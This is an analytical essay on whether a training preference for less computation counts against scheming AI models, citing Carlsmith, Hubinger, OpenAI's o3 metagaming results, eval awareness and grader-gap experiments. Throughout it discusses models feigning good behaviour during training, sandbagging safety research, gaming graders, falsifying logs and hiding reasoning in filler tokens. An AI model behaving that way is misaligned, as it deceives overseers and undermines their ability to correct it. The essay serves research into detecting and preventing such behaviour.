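Carlsmith considers a network with 1,000 layers that can perform up to 10,000 steps in sequence. If deciding to play along takes ten steps, and work on the task can't start until then, he estimates that scheming uses 0.1% of the available computation. But a schemer may need fewer parameters, because almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, whereas an honest model has to represent what its developers want. He puts that saving at no more than a millionth of a trillion-parameter model, or 0.0001%.

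Carlsmith concludes that the drawback of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of the simpler goal, though he calls the calculation hazy. The two percentages measure different resources, so a thousandfold difference between them doesn't show which one matters more to training. A network might do the extra reasoning in parallel with its task. It might also store the conclusion "do well in training" in its parameters, which would use more parameters but less computation. And training may be too imprecise for either difference to affect the result, since choices such as when to stop could easily matter more.

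Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, accepts that a preference for speed would count against schemers, which he calls deceptively aligned models. He sees "some real hope" in this, but not much. Developers build larger models because extra computation lets a model use simpler algorithms that generalise better, so he expects any preference for speed to weaken as models improve. His best guess is that training produces schemers by default.

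Carlsmith's main evidence is a set of translation models of different sizes. The smallest ones that could fit the training data almost perfectly did worse on new examples than both smaller and larger ones. This shows that picking the smallest adequate network is a bad idea, but not whether a large network tends to use short computations. He also reports an objection from the researcher Rohin Shah that current models don't fit their training data that closely.

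*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues, by contrast, that a preference for speed and simplicity together would work against deception. It distinguishes the number of steps a model takes on an average input from the size and the depth of an equivalent circuit. Reasoning that runs in parallel with the task makes a circuit larger but not necessarily deeper. "Cost" can therefore refer to several quantities, and a schemer may rank high on some of them and low on others.

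### If the bias fades with scale

The results on shortcuts could make cost-based arguments against scheming weakest for the models people worry about most. Some larger or more heavily pretrained language models relied less on easy cues. If that was because ease came to matter less, the few extra steps of reasoning that scheming takes should have little effect on whether a frontier model schemes.

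The extra steps would also shrink as a share of the total as models grow. For example, ten steps are 0.1% of 10,000 but only 0.01% of 100,000. A preference for solutions with fewer steps would therefore have a smaller effect in larger models, even if it stayed equally strong at every size.

But larger models probably did better on the word-overlap tests because they learned more from their errors on the rare pairs that contradicted the shortcut. The results therefore don't show that larger models have a weaker preference for easy solutions.

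Varied data weakens a shortcut by exposing its mistakes, as in the error-plus-cost example, but a schemer that performs as well as an honest model makes no such mistakes in training. Traps are the exception. If a schemer acts on a fake chance to copy itself to another computer, for example, it makes an error that training can punish. Hubinger expects traps to catch early schemers, but he thinks training on the results would mostly make a model more careful about when to defect.

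Greater capacity probably lowers the cost of scheming. Extra layers made it easier for Vompa and Tammet's transformers to deduce statements without writing out the steps, and could also make it easier for a model to deduce that good behaviour now leads to power later. This extrapolates from an artificial task, and nobody has measured the cost of scheming itself at different model sizes.

### If a weak bias can still break ties

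A bias that is too weak to override a difference in accuracy can still determine which of two equally accurate solutions a model learns. In the grammar tests, for example, some models mostly relied on the surface cue when both cues fitted the training data, even though a few counterexamples could shift them towards grammar.

In the cost-based argument, the schemer and the honest model are tied by assumption, so even a small preference for less computation might be enough. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* supports part of this. It describes three kinds of motives that could earn equally high reward:

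- wanting reward, or something close to it
- wanting something that the model can get only if its developers deploy it, which leads to scheming
- having a patchwork of narrow aims and habits that together cover the training tasks

Since reward can't separate these, other tendencies of training help decide which one a model ends up with. A preference for speed would favour reward-seekers over schemers, because reward-seekers skip the step from a distant goal to reward, and it might favour the patchwork over both. But a schemer could also rely on quick habits most of the time and reason about its goal only occasionally. Other factors, such as the large number of long-term goals that would lead to scheming, may favour schemers.

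The honest model may not earn the same reward as the schemer, either. If faulty tests reward cheating, a model that refuses to cheat earns less than a schemer that cheats to get through training. A preference for saving 0.1% of computation would hardly make up for that. The schemer can also lose reward, for example by deliberately doing badly on safety research or falling for a trap. Which of the two earns more then depends mostly on the quality of the rewards and the tests.

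Random variation between training runs can also outweigh a weak tie-breaker such as speed. McCoy, Min and Linzen's 100 BERT models had the same training data but relied on word overlap to very different degrees. Hubinger cites that study as evidence that small differences early in training can determine what a network learns to do. If they do, he sets speed aside and asks which kind of model training would reach first. He leans slightly towards the opposite view, that similar runs produce similar models, and treats speed as important only under that view.

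A tie-breaker could still change the odds. If it made schemers slightly less common across many training runs, that would be somewhat useful, but it would provide little reassurance about any one model.

### Learning ease and running cost

The first step of the argument concerns how much computation a model uses when it runs, which the evidence from shortcuts mostly doesn't address. A standard network does the same amount of arithmetic for every image, or for every token of text in a sequence of a given length. A classifier that identifies cows by the grass around them passes the picture through all its layers, just like one that detects the cow itself, so learning to rely on grass doesn't make the network run faster.

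In the experiments, an "easy" cue was one that a network could learn quickly or detect strongly, even if detecting it took as many steps as detecting a harder cue. The results therefore don't show that training favors models that run for less time, or that such a preference fades with scale.

Extra reasoning can still lower a fixed network's accuracy, because it may occupy layers or units that the task needs. Model size then acts as what Hubinger calls a "hard cap" on computation. If a network needs every layer for its task, scheming would cause errors that training would penalize, while a network with spare layers would lose no accuracy. This pressure against scheming should be strongest in small models that are barely good enough at their task, which are unlikely to be able to scheme.

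If training favors whatever is easiest to learn, it might even favor scheming. Hubinger argues that a model which already understands its training needs only a small change to become a schemer. Training has to turn one of its existing goals into a long-term one, and the model can then use its ordinary planning ability to scheme. It can work out what its developers want as it runs, without storing that as a goal. Training may need fewer changes to produce such a model, even though the model takes more computation to run.

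He also uses a shortcut to illustrate why training might favour deception. When colour and shape both predict an object's class, a network learns colour because training finds it more easily. He suspects that scheming has a similar advantage over honesty. A schemer also resembles a shortcut in that it behaves correctly in training but not elsewhere.

This conclusion depends on honesty being hard to learn. Carlsmith doubts that, because a model that already has a concept of what people would approve of may need very little change to adopt it as a goal. Developers also describe the behaviour they want, and pretraining text is full of people trying to do what others asked. So ease of learning could favour either honesty or scheming, depending on what the model knows when the relevant training begins. The shortcut experiments can't settle this, because none of them compared goals.

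### When extra thought costs tokens

Models that write out their reasoning use different amounts of computation on different inputs, because each additional token requires another pass through the network. Developers can reduce the reward for longer reasoning, which Hubinger suggests could make models prefer to use less computation on each input. He expects this to help with easy problems, where a model has no use for deception, but not with hard ones that need long reasoning anyway.

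Suppose two hypothetical models each solve 80% of their problems and get a reward of 1 for each solution. The honest model writes 2,000 tokens per problem, and the schemer writes the same 2,000 plus 20 about why it should cooperate with training.

| Penalty per 1,000 tokens | Honest model's average reward | Schemer's average reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8000 | 0.8000 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.7800 | 0.7798 | 0.0002 |
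| 0.10 | 0.6000 | 0.5980 | 0.0020 |

Without a penalty, the reward doesn't favour the honest model. With the mild penalty, the difference in reward between the two models is tiny compared with the random variation from solving or failing a problem. It would take about 32 million attempts by each model for the difference to reach twice its standard error. The schemer would earn more reward than the honest model if its extra thoughts raised its success rate by more than 0.02 percentage points, perhaps by helping it guess what the grader rewards.

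The training method can make length matter more. GRPO, the method used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, compares several answers to the same problem and scales their rewards by how much those rewards vary. If all the answers are correct, their rewards differ only because of the length penalty. If the answers' lengths have a standard deviation of 500 tokens, it would take about 5,000 attempts with the extra thoughts and 5,000 without them to distinguish the 20 extra tokens from random variation in length. But training can favour the shorter reasoning only if the model sometimes leaves the extra thoughts out.

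*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) predicts that a mild penalty wouldn't be enough. It gives a 75% probability that scheming would survive if a model's reasoning were started off with a short passage of scheming and the model then received about as much reinforcement learning as DeepSeek-R1-Zero. This is only a forecast, but it is notable in a post that argues for less concern about scheming.

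The post's reassurance comes instead from pretraining on human text, which makes a model's reasoning fairly human and mostly harmless, and from the fact that the same parameters produce its short answers and its long reasoning. A model with too little computation to scheme in short answers may therefore carry a harmless disposition over to long ones. Limited computation would then help indirectly, even if no penalty ever removed a scheming thought. The post's estimate of the chance of scheming falls from about 25% to 15% for the first AI systems that could speed up alignment research tenfold.

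A stronger penalty can remove reasoning that the task needs, and Carlsmith notes that some ways of favouring speed come close to using less capable models. It may also stop a model from writing out its reasoning while the model still reasons internally. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff, 2026) measures how well 14 models do on 43 benchmarks without writing any reasoning. For each model, it estimates how long a person would need for the questions that the model answered correctly half the time.

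The figure for GPT-5.5 was about three minutes. The time models reach has doubled roughly every year since 2019, though the interval for the doubling time is wide (167 to 691 days), and another language model estimated many of the human times. Ward and colleagues think three minutes of reasoning might be enough to recognise a test, but probably not to decide to feign good behaviour throughout training. If the trend continued, models would reach about 25 minutes by 2030.

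Models may also think using tokens that seem to contain no reasoning. Redwood Research made Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition maths problems immediately, and it got 45% right. Adding meaningless filler, such as a list of numbers, before the answer raised this to 51%. A schemer could perhaps use the tokens of its ordinary work in the same way, and then its extra thinking wouldn't make its reasoning any longer.

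### Whether training removes unneeded reasoning

In one well-documented case, a model thought more about tests and graders as training went on, although it should have thought about them less if training pruned every thought that a task doesn't require. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI describes part of the reinforcement learning of its model o3, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the training tasks included no alignment tests.

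Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in such thoughts. OpenAI also measured metagaming, its term for any reasoning about grading or oversight that goes beyond the given scenario. In a test where the model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty, metagaming became steadily more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

This is evidence against a strong tendency to limit reasoning to the task, but the extra reasoning may have been useful. A model that works out how a task is graded can get more reward, and OpenAI believes that metagaming is broadly useful for this reason. Awareness of alignment tests stayed at zero on capability tests, where it would not have helped. The increase is therefore consistent with a model learning to use tokens where they tend to be useful. The strength of the evidence against a preference for brevity also depends on whether the run penalised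 length.

Later training didn't reliably remove metagaming. Between the end of that run and the released o3, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7% on the log test, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% on an impossible programming task. On a test where a high score would block the model's deployment, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. The large fall on the log test is hard to interpret, because o3 may still have such thoughts but no longer write them down. OpenAI is still trying to determine whether that happened.

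Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 shows signs of the same trend. A FAR.AI talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, quotes Anthropic's report on the model as finding that it voiced awareness of being tested more often as training progressed. In Tülu 3, a habit learned from accidental patterns survived reinforcement learning even though it caused wrong answers, so training can leave behaviour in place that lowers performance and has no benefit to explain it.

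What a model writes about graders doesn't show whether it acts on those thoughts. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders rewarded a certain coding style and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wanted the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The measure is

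grader gap = rate of the style when graders reward it − rate when graders reward its opposite

If the first copy used the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 25%, the gap would be 45 percentage points in the grader's favour.

The gap tended to grow during o3's reinforcement learning, while the gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed small. The model's honesty also depended increasingly on what it believed the grader rewarded. As a check, the researchers applied the method to an open model that others had trained to cheat on tasks. Its average gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

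In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, training strengthened the tendency to follow the grader instead of the user, even though this takes an extra inference about what the grader will reward. A schemer would need to make a similar inference. But the experiment doesn't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal. Only the second could be a schemer, so the experiment shows that part of the reasoning needed for scheming can survive training, but not that scheming itself does.

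### Measuring the bias directly

A direct test would separate how much computation a rule takes to run from how easy it is to learn. Researchers could teach a network two rules for the same task, one that takes two steps of deduction and one that takes six. They would first give it extra practice on the longer rule, until it could learn either rule from the same number of examples. Then they would train it on data that both rules fit equally well, and test it on cases where the rules give different answers.

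If networks still preferred the two-step rule, ease of learning couldn't explain it. Repeating the experiment on the same data with different numbers of layers would show whether the preference fades as spare capacity grows. If results varied as much as BERT's did on HANS, with a standard deviation of 12 points, detecting a 5-point difference between two sizes would take roughly 46 runs of each.

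*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* proposes an experiment on written reasoning that researchers could run at several model sizes and length penalties. Some models would start with a 20-token passage of scheming and others with an irrelevant passage of the same length. If both passages disappeared at the same rate, the penalty would be acting on length alone. If the scheming passage lasted longer, its content would probably be earning reward.

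The researchers would also have to check what remains after the passage disappears. They could give the model an apparently safe opportunity to misbehave and compare its behavior with that of a model that never had the passage. They could also use the contrastive method to measure the grader gap before and after training at each size. If a penalty shortened the reasoning but left the gap unchanged, it would have saved tokens without changing what the model responds to.
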